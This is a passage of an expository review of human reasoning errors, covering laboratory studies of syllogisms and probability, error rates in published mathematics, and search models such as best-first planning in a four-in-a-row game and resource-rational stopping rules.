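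A syllogism draws a conclusion about two groups from two premises, each linking one of the groups to a third. Each premise takes one of four forms (all, some, none, or some are not), and the terms can be arranged in four ways, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pairs of premises. If every group has at least one member, 27 of the pairs have a valid conclusion.

Syllogisms vary enormously in difficulty. Nearly everyone can see that if all the artists are bakers and all the bakers are cyclists, then all the artists are cyclists. Few people see that if none of the artists is a baker and all the bakers are cyclists, then some of the cyclists, namely the bakers, are not artists. Many conclude instead that none of the artists is a cyclist, but an artist could be a cyclist without being a baker.

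Psychologists have explained errors in syllogistic reasoning in many ways. One explanation is that people reverse "all A are B" into "all B are A", the same mistake as reversing "if A then B" into "if B then A". In 2012 Khemlani and Johnson-Laird tested the theories of syllogistic reasoning against data from six studies and found none of them adequate, so the cause of the errors is less well established than their pattern.

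What people already believe also affects their judgement. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed from their premises. Half of the conclusions were valid and half were not, and in each half some were believable and others were not. One of the invalid arguments had the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Its conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, is true but does not follow. Across three experiments people accepted the conclusions at these rates:

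| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

On average, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points, and believability raised it by 47. The participants took logic into account, but they were influenced more by whether the conclusion was plausible than by whether it followed from the premises.

Belief also affected judgements of invalid arguments (61 points) more than judgements of valid ones (33 points). This may be because people examine an argument closely only when they dislike its conclusion, much as Locke complained. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued instead that a believable conclusion mostly makes people readier to answer "valid", without changing how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. On either account, people err in favour of what they already believe.

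Mistakes in probability can be just as widespread. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared about social justice and joined demonstrations as a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent of participants chose the second. This breaks a basic rule of probability. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first.

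Other researchers have reproduced the result many times, but the share of people who make the error depends heavily on the wording. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, participants estimated what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. When the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, only 25 per cent did. Klaus Fiedler (1988) found a similar drop, from 91 to 22 per cent, when he asked how many of 100 women like Linda belonged in each group. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about how to interpret such results, later ran joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In 2001 they reported that asking for numbers did not always remove the error.

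### Mistakes in published mathematics

Participants in these experiments usually have no training in logic, no time to prepare and little reason to care about the answer, whereas mathematicians have the training, the time and a reason to care, and colleagues check their work before it is published.

Hardly anyone has measured how often mathematicians go wrong. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Lamport (2022) classified 84 reviews by the algebraist George Bergman, one of the few reviewers for *Mathematical Reviews* who read the papers carefully. By Lamport's count, 28 of them reported a serious error, meaning a false statement that the author had believed and could not easily correct. In 11 of these the result itself was wrong. The sample is small, not random, and limited to one reviewer's field, and deciding what the author believed takes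 judgement. Lamport had classified the first 51 reviews about 25 years earlier and found the same proportion of errors.

Whether mathematicians are "often" wrong depends on whether one counts papers or steps. A paper contains many steps, so even a low error rate per step can leave a third of papers with an error. If each paper has 300 steps and errors occur independently, a third of papers will contain at least one error when the author goes wrong about once in 740 steps.

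A much larger survey is less trustworthy. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used an AI system to examine tens of thousands of mathematics papers and reported error rates between 3.6 and 13.6 per cent, depending on the field. He reports no systematic human check of the system's findings, and his figures conflict. For example, he gives the error rate in category theory as 0 per cent in one place and 6.1 per cent in another.

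Formal proof languages offer a stricter test, because every assumption has to be written down. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main theorems of 50 papers from the Annals, one of the most prestigious mathematics journals, into the language Lean. Seven of the papers had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false. In one case, a positive number was supposed to be no larger than a multiple of the logarithm of a size ℓ. This fails when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then 0, so the theorem needed the assumption that ℓ is at least 2. Most of the omissions were this trivial, and adding the missing assumption repairs the theorem.

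The translators made mistakes too. They carefully reviewed all 50 translations by hand, but a later audit by AI systems found errors they had missed in 11 of them. The team had favoured theorems that were easy to translate, so neither figure is an estimate for mathematics as a whole.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians, that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) confirms that the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42 per cent of them, correcting 135 of the original 350 problems and removing 12.

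Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. Epoch doesn't break them down by type, so some may have been slips in wording rather than in reasoning. Even so, AI systems all scored higher on the corrected set, presumably because some answers that Epoch had marked wrong were right.

False proofs can survive for years even when many people read them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, an English barrister, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. He imagined a map with one country left to colour. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of countries. A country with five neighbours sometimes needed two such swaps. Either swap works alone, but making both can leave two neighbouring countries with the same colour. Percy Heawood found this error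 in 1890. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 using a computer.

Kempe's case may be typical in that his proof was flawed but his claim was true. Gwern writes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than false claims, although he admits that the evidence is anecdotal. Lamport's numbers support this, since 17 of the 28 errors were in proofs whose results the reviews did not call incorrect. But a gap in a proof can still do damage until it is fixed. The cryptographer Bernstein's list of faulty proofs includes one from 2010 by Brandão and Plenio, who both later joined the team that pointed out the error. That error cast doubt on several other results.

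Greiffenhagen found that mathematicians see peer review as adding "a bit of certainty". Referees sometimes disagree about whether an argument is a proof. A result becomes accepted over time, as other mathematicians use it and find no problems.

### Which standard should people meet?

Everyone agrees that Kempe made a mistake, and he would have agreed himself. The laboratory results are more controversial because critics can say that the experimenters applied the wrong standard or that the participants answered a different question. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) contrasts an axiomatic standard, which measures people's reasoning against the rules of logic or probability, with an adaptive standard, which measures how well their reasoning works in the situations they usually face, given the effort that thinking takes.

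The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show ordinary people to be incompetent reasoners. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, the grammar a speaker has mastered, and performance, what she actually says when tired, distracted or lost in a long sentence. Linguists work out the grammar of a language from what its speakers find acceptable, so they could not discover that all the speakers have it wrong. Cohen thought that theories of good reasoning similarly rest on which basic rules of inference seem right to people on reflection, so a correct theory also describes people's competence. He concluded that errors in the laboratory must come from lapses, misleading questions or a lack of special training.

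Cohen's argument works only if accepting a rule after reflection is enough to make it right. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already given a counterexample in 1980. Many gamblers believe, even after thinking about it, that black is more likely after a long run of red on a roulette wheel. On Cohen's view this rule would be correct for them, yet betting by it loses money at the same rate as any other bet on the wheel, and nobody who knows how the wheel works has reason to believe it.

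In 2000, Keith Stanovich and Richard West argued that if errors were only passing lapses, a person's mistakes on one task should not predict her mistakes on another. But they found that people who did well on one reasoning task tended to do well on others. People with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, were also more likely to give the standard answer to the abstract selection task and to syllogisms with misleading conclusions. Stanovich and West took this as some support for the standard answers, since the people best able to work through a problem tended to give them.

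Stanovich and West's results are strong evidence against random lapses as the whole explanation. They are compatible with another version of Cohen's defence, in which everyone has the same competence but some people have less working memory to apply it with. High scorers may also just be better at guessing what a test-setter wants. In 2008 Stanovich and West reported that several well-known biases were almost unrelated to cognitive ability, so for those biases the argument does not support the standard answer.

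Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended people's card choices in another way. In their view people treat the selection task as a question about cards in general, and choose the cards from which they expect to learn most. Suppose that one card in ten has a D and one in five has a 3, and that someone thinks it equally likely that the rule holds or that letters and numbers are unrelated. The expected information from each card, in bits, is then:

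| Card | Chance of the telling result if the rule holds | Chance if letters and numbers are unrelated | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 behind it: 100% | 20% | 0.61 |
| 3 | D behind it: 50% | 10% | 0.15 |
| 7 | D behind it: 0% | 10% | 0.05 |
| K | 3 behind it: 11% | 20% | 0.01 |

The 7 card could refute the rule outright, but it would usually show some letter other than D whether or not the rule was true. On average, the 3 card is three times as informative as the 7 card. So when D and 3 are rare, an efficient investigator would choose cards in the order D, 3, 7, K, which is also the usual order of people's choices. The same reasoning explains why someone testing whether all ravens are black looks at ravens rather than searching through everything that isn't black.

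However, Wason's rule was about four cards on a table, so there is no need to sample, and nobody can be sure that the rule is true without turning over the 7. Ragni and colleagues also object that the theory predicts which pairs of cards people will tend to choose together, but not how many people will make each selection. They prefer Johnson-Laird and Wason's 1970 theory, in which people differ in how well they understand the importance of counterexamples.

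Kellen and Klauer, whose abstract appears in the post *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), dispute that preference. They argue that the winning model often fails to fit the data and is non-identifiable, meaning that different settings of the model can predict the same results. Neither side is neutral, since Johnson-Laird helped devise the winning theory and Klauer the runner-up. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, a supplement to the 2018 meta-analysis, lists sixteen theories of the task, so there is reason to be cautious about any explanation of why people choose the wrong cards.

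Gerd Gigerenzer instead asks whether a way of thinking succeeds in the environment where people use it. He and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the students in Chicago correctly chose San Diego. All of the German students did, although they knew far less about American cities. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, so they chose the name they recognised. This heuristic works because larger cities tend to appear more often in the news, but people who know both names may be unable to use it.

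Gigerenzer applies similar reasoning to the Linda problem. In ordinary conversation "probable" can mean plausible or well supported, and Linda's description supports the idea that she is a feminist. The best evidence for his reading is that people make fewer errors when they count women instead of judging probabilities. But heuristics that fit one environment can fail in another, and people now face medical statistics and contracts as well as questions about familiar places. Gigerenzer's standard also still depends on correct answers. He counts the German students as successful because San Diego was larger.

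Fiedler and Elqayam, in *Pragmatics*, use the selection task to argue that some problems have more than one correct solution, depending on how people reasonably interpret them. This is a good reason to check how participants understood the question. Their argument is less helpful for mistaken answers that fit no sensible interpretation of the instructions.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman questioned whether logic is a theory of reasoning. He argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic specifies what follows from what, but not what people should believe. Suppose someone believes that all the shops in her street close at six, and that the bakery is in her street. It follows that the bakery closes at six. If she then sees it open at seven, she should give up one of her beliefs rather than accept the conclusion. People also should not try to believe everything that follows from what they know,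 since most of it is trivial and would clutter the mind.

Harman's distinction makes belief bias look more sensible. In ordinary life, an absurd conclusion is a good reason to suspect the premises, even when the argument is valid. Evans, Barston and Pollard asked about validity, so rejecting a valid argument was still the wrong answer to their question. But a person who misjudges a syllogism may change her beliefs wisely, and experiments on validity alone do not measure whether she does.

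These disputes weaken some of the evidence more than the rest. The Linda problem is open to objections about the meaning of "probable", and the card choices may reflect a sensible strategy carried over to an unusual task. It is harder to defend people who accept an invalid argument because they like its conclusion. Errors in proofs are harder still to excuse, because mathematicians accept the standard they have failed to meet. So we can still say that people often reason wrongly, although nobody can give a single error rate.

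### Which errors are random?

In a search, the number of errors people make matters less than whether they keep making the same ones. One sign of repeated errors is that many people give the same wrong answer. Wason's four cards can be selected in sixteen ways, including choosing none. If the 351 people in Stahl and colleagues' experiment had chosen at random, about 22 would have made each selection. Instead, 99 chose D and 3, and 92 chose D alone.

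Ragni and colleagues tested this pattern more carefully by simulating the same experiment 10,000 times, assuming that people like some cards more than others and choose each one separately. They then measured how unpredictable the selections were. The simulations averaged 3.13 bits, and none came as low as the 2.8 bits in the real data. People therefore choose cards in combinations, which suggests that they share a way of approaching the problem rather than making independent slips.

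Belief bias is also systematic, since it pushes each person towards what they already think. So is the preference for the feminist bank teller, at least under the original wording. Pilditch describes errors in combining evidence as systematic because people consistently give some information too much or too little weight. Errors on syllogisms are probably a mixture of systematic errors and occasional slips. Reading "all A are B" as "all B are A" is a habit, but someone can also lose track of a premise once and get it right the next time. Most experiments give each person a problem only once, so they can't distinguish habits from slips.

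Mathematicians make both kinds of error. An author who forgets the case ℓ = 1 may notice the omission on a second reading, and a fresh reader may see it at once. Other omissions have a lasting cause. Browning and colleagues found that authors often rely on unwritten conventions that specialists share. A referee from the same field would fill in the missing assumption without noticing that it was missing.

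A false theorem in the literature can also cause errors in papers that rely on it. In the first 51 reviews that Lamport examined, two papers reached incorrect results because they relied on other papers that were wrong. Rechecking the steps in those two papers, however carefully, would not have revealed the problem.

Taking a vote can make a systematic error look well supported. Among the 351 people given the four cards, the most common selection was D and 3, which is wrong. A separate majority vote on each card would have chosen D alone, which is also wrong.

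## Can an error-prone reasoner be modelled as a search?

A search model can describe people who reason incorrectly, so reasoning errors alone don't refute the claim that people reason by searching. The generator may never produce the best candidate, a heuristic may rate it too low, or the search may stop too soon. Psychologists have built models with these faults and compared them with what people do.

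### A board game with blunders

One of the most detailed models comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which studied planning in a larger version of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so nobody can examine them all.

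The model chooses a move in four steps:

1. It looks at the legal moves and gives each resulting position a score. The score depends on how close the pieces are to the centre and on how many useful patterns each side has, such as three in a row with the fourth square empty.
2. It prunes the moves that score much worse than the best one, which means that it never considers them again.
3. It follows the most promising line of play one move further, assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply, and revises the scores.
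4. It repeats the pruning and the looking ahead until the outcome is certain or a random stopping rule ends the search. Then it plays the move with the highest score.

Computer scientists call this best-first search. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the first move and finds a reply for White that lowers the move's score to 0.3. The second move now has the higher score, so the model explores it next.

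So far this is an ordinary game-playing program. To make it play like a person, the researchers added three sources of random error. The model adds noise to every score, occasionally makes a completely random move, and drops some patterns at random before each search to simulate a player overlooking them.

Dropped patterns explain some typically human blunders, such as missing a winning move. The model prunes low-scoring moves before it checks whether any remaining move wins the game. If it has dropped the four in a row that a move would complete, it may give that move a low score and discard it before checking whether it wins.

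The model can make systematic errors as well. A player who gives too much weight to the centre of the board will overrate central moves in every game. Since the weights and the pruning threshold differ from person to person, the researchers fitted the model to each player separately.

In the first experiment, 40 people played one another without a time limit. The model correctly predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. With 20 empty squares on the board, a random guess would be right 5 per cent of the time. The predictions got worse when the researchers removed the model's look-ahead search or stopped it from dropping patterns.

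In a second experiment, people chose between two moves in difficult positions. The error-prone search model predicted 58.6 per cent of these choices, only a little better than chance. It still predicted them better than a model that always makes an objectively correct move and picks at random when several are equally good.

A model can miss 59 per cent of moves without leaving out most of what people do, if many of those moves are unpredictable. To find out how many moves could be predicted, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) trained neural networks on nearly 10 million games from a mobile app in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*. The best network predicted 41.7 per cent of moves in new games, and the search model, with one set of parameters for all players, predicted 34.9 per cent. The network could learn almost any pattern in the data, so its score suggests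 that much of people's play is unpredictable from the board alone.

The gap of seven percentage points is a better measure of what the search model lacks. The original model's errors were roughly like people's, but in some positions it scored its own attacking moves so highly that it pruned the move that would have stopped the opponent from winning. People did not systematically make this mistake. Kuperwajs and colleagues added a weight for immediate threats, which closed about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network on their main measure of fit.

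### What changes with practice

The model can also separate the reasons for playing badly. Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, and their average rating rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. A player rated 90 points above an opponent can expect to score about 63 per cent.

Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed about 36 points of the gain from practice to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns. The weights people gave to the patterns did not improve. Among 1,000 users of the mobile app the weights did improve, but these players had started with worse ones.

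More time did not have the same effect as more practice. When the researchers allowed 5, 10 or 20 seconds for a move, people planned further ahead with the longer limits but did not play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts owe their skill mainly to recognising patterns or to looking ahead, as Gobet and Waters (2023) note in *Searching for answers*. In this game the two seem to be connected. After seeing a board for ten seconds, experienced players reproduced a three in a row more reliably than novices did, and in one example position they succeeded 84 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent for novices. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that quicker recognition lets experts evaluate more positions in the same time, and so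 plan further ahead.

### Pruning after a loss

Pruning is unavoidable in a large search, but people sometimes prune in the wrong place. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a planning task with six boxes on a screen. Players used two keys to move from box to box, and each move won or lost them a fixed amount. They had to plan two to eight moves to earn as much as possible.

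Some moves brought a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. Suppose one path loses 70 and then wins 140, while another loses 20 and then wins 20. The first path earns 70 overall and the second earns nothing. But a player who stops thinking about the first path once they reach the loss will value it at −70 and choose the second.

The volunteers often behaved like this player. They could accept a large loss for a larger gain when they had few moves to plan, but tended to avoid the same loss deep in a longer sequence. A model that considered every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of their choices. The best model predicted 91 per cent. It included a separate tendency to stop thinking after large losses and an attraction to boxes that had been rewarding in the past.

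The volunteers seem to have left the later part of the path out of their search, rather than considering it and giving the loss too much weight. Huys and colleagues found that the volunteers disliked losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked gains of the same size, but adding this difference to the best model didn't improve it.

For the group that faced losses of 140, pruning was harmless because an equally good path always avoided the loss. In the other two groups, pruning cost money, and it cost the most where the loss was only 70. Yet the researchers found no difference in how readily the groups pruned. They concluded that pruning after a loss is a reflex that people don't adjust to its cost. Such pruning is a systematic error in the generator because it removes the same good paths each time.

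### Errors as the price of stopping

Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited time and computing power. By this definition, some errors are worth making because avoiding them would take too much thought. An account of rationality that ignored these limits would count every missed winning move as a failure, however long the player would have needed to find it. Lieder takes the idea from artificial intelligence research on bounded optimality, where the goal is the best program that a particular machine can run.

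In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths turn this definition into a method for explaining behaviour. A researcher works out the best strategy for a mind with certain limits, then compares people's behaviour with it. Lieder and Griffiths argue that this method can reconcile people's most impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality.

The decision to stop searching is a simple case. Suppose a player has 20 possible moves. Each is worth between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely, and the player learns a move's value only by examining it. Examining a move takes time and effort equivalent to losing c points.

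If the best move so far is worth x, the next one has a chance of (100 − x)/100 of being better. When it is better, the average improvement is (100 − x)/2. One more look is therefore worth

(100 − x)/100 × (100 − x)/2 = (100 − x)²/200

points on average. The player should continue as long as this is more than c. If c is 2, the two are equal when x is 80, so the player should stop at the first move worth at least 80.

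| Cost of examining a move | Stop at a value of | Moves examined, on average | Chance of missing the best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 8.8 | 37% |
| 2 | 80 | 4.9 | 67% |
| 8 | 60 | 2.5 | 86% |

If examining each move deducts 2 points, a player who follows the best possible policy will miss the best move two times in three. A player who examined all 20 moves would lose 40 points to find a move worth, on average, about 5 points more. An observer who looked only at the chosen moves would still call the first player's reasoning poor.

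A blind spot can similarly do more good than harm. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, participants looked for winning moves in another game where players try to get pieces in a row, and they could first try out moves on a separate board. They concentrated on sequences that their own last move had made possible. This strategy made them overlook their opponent's winning moves, but in these endgames it still worked better than the other strategies the researchers compared.

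Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, tested whether people plan optimally given the effort planning takes. Participants planned with a mouse, so the researchers could record which possibilities they looked at and when they stopped. People's planning broadly matched the optimal strategy and changed when that strategy changed, although some systematic differences remained. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that people choose when to stop more sensibly than the random stopping rule in their model. The rule often continues the search after the decision is settled, so the model probably overestimates how far ahead people plan.

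Critics can object that an account of this kind will fit any behaviour. A researcher who sees the behaviour first, and then chooses how much time and effort to assume thinking takes, can make almost any mistake look optimal. If someone stops early, for example, the researcher can assume that thinking was hard for her. Lieder and Griffiths start from the problem that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation. Requiring the mechanism to be optimal narrows the choice only if something also restricts the assumptions about time and effort.

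But researchers can estimate the effort of thinking in one situation and use it to predict behaviour in another. Suppose a player stops at 80 in the example, which implies that examining a move takes effort worth 2 points. If the experimenter doubles the value of every point, the same effort is worth only 1 new point, so the player should stop at about 86. If she still stops at 80, either the estimate was wrong or she isn't stopping optimally. Researchers can also measure the benefits of thinking. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found that players spend longer on positions where more thought is more useful.

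This reply answers the objection for particular models, but not for the general thesis that human errors are optimal. The experiment by Huys and colleagues is a problem for that thesis, because people pruned just as readily when pruning cost them more. The thesis could still hold if suppressing the reflex takes effort, or if the reflex is useful in most of life. But until someone measures that effort or usefulness separately, its value can simply be chosen to fit the result.

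### A search that allows for its own errors

The models so far make errors but don't account for them. A searcher could instead treat its own judgements as uncertain evidence. Hansson and Mayer (1989), in *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning*, built a program that does this and compared it with one that treats every estimate as correct.

Their program combines estimates that constrain one another. Suppose place A is 17 feet from the goal and place B is one foot from A. Then B must be between 16 and 18 feet from the goal. If place C is one foot from B and 19 feet from the goal, B must be exactly 18 feet away. When the estimates are uncertain, the program uses probabilities in the same way, so an estimate of 19 feet for C makes it more likely that B is 18 feet away.

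They tested both programs on the Eight Puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. The program that allowed for errors chose a move towards the solution more than 70 per cent of the time after examining about 175 positions. The second program needed about 6 million positions to do as well. Even that success rate overstates the second program's ability, because a random move would have been right nearly 69 per cent of the time on the puzzles in its test.

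The advantage depended on knowing how large the errors usually were. Hansson and Mayer had worked this out from the solutions to every possible position of the puzzle, which would be impossible for most problems. With a much smaller sample of solved puzzles, their program needed about 750 positions to reach 70 per cent. That is still a very large saving, but a reasoner with no record of past mistakes couldn't achieve it.

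### A noisy machine for mathematics

*Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (Wolpert and Kinney, 2020) models the community of mathematicians as a single machine that can make a mistake at any step. The machine is a kind of Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It chooses each step at random, with fixed probabilities, whereas an ordinary Turing machine always does the same thing in the same situation.

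One tape lists the questions that mathematicians are working on, and another lists the claims that they have accepted. A question consists of a formal system and a string of symbols. A claim adds one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The system proves the statement | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Antitheorem | The system proves that the statement is false | 1 + 1 = 3 |
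| Not a well-formed formula | The string breaks the grammar of the system | 1 + = |
| Undecidable | The system proves neither the statement nor its negation | A statement of the kind that Gödel constructed |

The machine repeatedly adds new questions to the first tape, tries to answer them, and moves each answered question and its verdict to the second tape, without ever stopping. It may also delete an earlier claim. It works out the answers on other tapes, which Wolpert and Kinney leave unspecified. Their model is therefore compatible with any of the searches described above, but it does not predict how people find a proof.

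If the machine started again from blank tapes, it might reach different verdicts. Wolpert and Kinney assume that the probabilities settle down in the long run, and that the final list never gives two verdicts on the same question. They can then define the answer distribution, which is the probability of each verdict v for a question q:

P(v | q) = P(q receives verdict v) ÷ P(q receives any verdict)

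In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible histories of mathematics, a certain question is settled in 800. The statement is judged a theorem in 760 of these and an antitheorem in 40, so the answer distribution assigns 95 per cent to the first verdict and 5 per cent to the second. A machine that never made mistakes would assign 100 per cent to the verdict that follows from the rules of the formal system.

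This picture avoids the absurd implication of some logical models of knowledge that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows every theorem that follows from them. Wolpert and Kinney suggest that even a little noise might limit how many theorems a reasoner can know with a given probability, though they do not prove it.

They also use the model to explain why mathematicians are more confident in a result when several arguments support it. The explanation is easiest to follow with odds, which compare the probability that a statement will turn out to be a theorem (t) with the probability that it won't (not t). Suppose that someone now finds an argument c<sub>1</sub> for the statement. By Bayes' theorem,

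P(t | c<sub>1</sub>) = P(c<sub>1</sub> | t) × P(t) ÷ P(c<sub>1</sub>)

and the same formula holds with "not t" in place of t. Dividing one by the other removes P(c<sub>1</sub>) and gives

new odds = old odds × P(c<sub>1</sub> | t) ÷ P(c<sub>1</sub> | not t)

The last two terms form the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the argument is if the statement is a theorem than if it isn't. Each further argument multiplies the odds again, but its likelihood ratio has to take the earlier arguments into account. For the second argument it is

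P(c<sub>2</sub> | c<sub>1</sub>, t) ÷ P(c<sub>2</sub> | c<sub>1</sub>, not t)

If the odds start even and three independent arguments each have a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, then 16:1, then 64:1. The probability rises from 50 per cent to 98.5 per cent, although each argument alone would have raised it only to 80 per cent.

The result depends heavily on whether the arguments are independent. If the second and third merely restate the first, mathematicians would have found them equally often whether or not the statement was a theorem. Their likelihood ratios are then 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Arguments that rely on the same doubtful lemma raise the odds, but by less than independent arguments would.

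For this derivation, Wolpert and Kinney define mathematical truth as what the community of mathematicians will claim in the far future. They also assume that today's mathematicians assign the right probabilities to those claims. So the odds are 64 to 1 that future mathematicians will call the statement a theorem. If everyone made the same systematic error forever, a false statement could have high odds of being accepted.

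This definition is hard to reconcile with the rest of their model. Elsewhere they call a verdict mistaken when it differs from the one the formal system assigns, and the community could fail to meet that standard forever. The odds can be calculated under either standard. But someone who wants to know whether a statement follows from the axioms needs likelihood ratios for that question, and predictions about future opinion provide them only if future opinion is reliable.

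### An error or a different goal?

Researchers who model errors usually infer people's mistakes from their answers, but different mistakes can lead to the same answer. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

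The researchers started with a program that solved the puzzle correctly, used a language model to generate small changes to it, and kept only the versions that produced exactly the same wrong grid as a participant. They found such a program for 49 per cent of the wrong answers they examined. These programs differed from the correct one by about three lines on average. In one case, the participant seemed to have picked the rightmost object instead of the least common one, a rule that fitted the first two examples but failed on the third.

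Many wrong answers therefore look like the result of a sensible but slightly wrong rule. However, the researchers had tried to exclude careless slips, so the figure does not apply to errors in general. For a typical wrong answer, they also found two different programs that fitted it equally well. In about 2 per cent of the wrong attempts that their programs could reproduce, the rule fitted every example the participant had seen. It is hard to say what these participants did wrong, except that they did not choose the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind.

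Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is worse when the person's goal is unknown too. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. In their account, a planner p is anything that turns a goal R into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the planner and the goal. Suppose that a player in the board game leaves a winning square empty and plays elsewhere. The obvious explanation is that she wants to win but sometimes overlooks things. But at least three others predict all of her moves just as well:

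- She plans perfectly, and her goal is to make exactly the moves that she makes.
- She always does the worst thing for her goal, and her goal is to avoid making those moves.
- She has no goal, and simply makes those moves out of habit.

These explanations are absurd, but more observations of her play cannot rule them out, because each can fit whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Each absurd explanation needs little more than a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. The obvious explanation must also describe her goal and all her weaknesses, so it may well be more complicated.

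Observers therefore need assumptions that do not come from the behaviour, though these are often easy to justify in a laboratory. Van Opheusden and colleagues told their participants the aim of the game, and we can reasonably assume that most of them tried to win, even though their pay did not depend on it. The researchers also recorded eye movements. In most of the example positions where a player missed a move that the version of the model without dropped patterns rated best, the player had not looked at that square. This suggests an oversight, if we assume that people look at the moves they are considering.

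The same problem affects the claim that people often reason wrongly. On Wason's four cards, choosing D and 3 is a poor way to test a rule about those cards, but Oaksford and Chater see it as a good way to learn about cards in general. The choices alone don't show which goal people had. Asking them may help, if they know and are willing to say.

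## When do errors make a search unreliable?

Whether errors make a search unreliable depends on which part of the search goes wrong and whether the same mistake recurs when someone repeats the work. A search can make thousands of mistakes and still accept only right answers, or accept a wrong answer because of a single mistake. The number of mistakes people make, which the argument from human error relies on, is therefore not enough to show that their reasoning is an unreliable search.

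### Errors in the generator

If the tester is always right, a bad generator only slows the search. If the generator proposes the right candidate one time in 1,000, the search examines 1,000 candidates on average. If it does so one time in a million, the search takes a thousand times as long, but its answer is just as certain. Levin's universal search is an extreme case, since almost all the programs it runs produce nonsense.

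In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers, such as 2, 4, 6 and 6, and has to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. A solution, such as (6 + 2 − 4) × 6, is easy to check but harder to find. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) gave five AI language models 25 of these games and 75 other problems. Every model got at least 86 per cent of the basic arithmetic right, but all did much worse at the game. Three newer models also struggled in June 2025, when the researchers stopped them from writing code.

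Rahman and Mishra conclude that the models carried out known procedures well but searched poorly, though later models may do better. The weakness they found was in the generator, because the models could do the three simple calculations needed to check a solution. Four numbers can be arranged in 24 orders, with 64 choices of operations and 5 ways of placing the brackets, which makes at most 7,680 expressions. A program needs no intuition about numbers to try them all and find any solution that exists, so the researchers ruled out code.

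A systematic error in the generator is more serious, because the generator may never propose the right candidate. People who stop thinking about a path once it leads to a loss will miss the same good paths every time. The search then fails without accepting a wrong answer. One remedy is to take some candidates from a source that doesn't share the bias. If every tenth candidate comes from a complete list, the search will eventually reach a solution if one exists, and it will take at most ten times as long as working through the list alone. For larger problems, the list is usually too long to be useful, and a colleague who thinks differently is more help.

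### Errors in the steps

Many candidates are chains of steps, and one bad step can spoil the whole chain. The philosopher and logician Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, considers someone who judges each step of a proof with a 1 per cent chance of error. The chance of judging 100 steps correctly is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%

and it falls below 14 per cent for 200 steps and below 2 per cent for 400.

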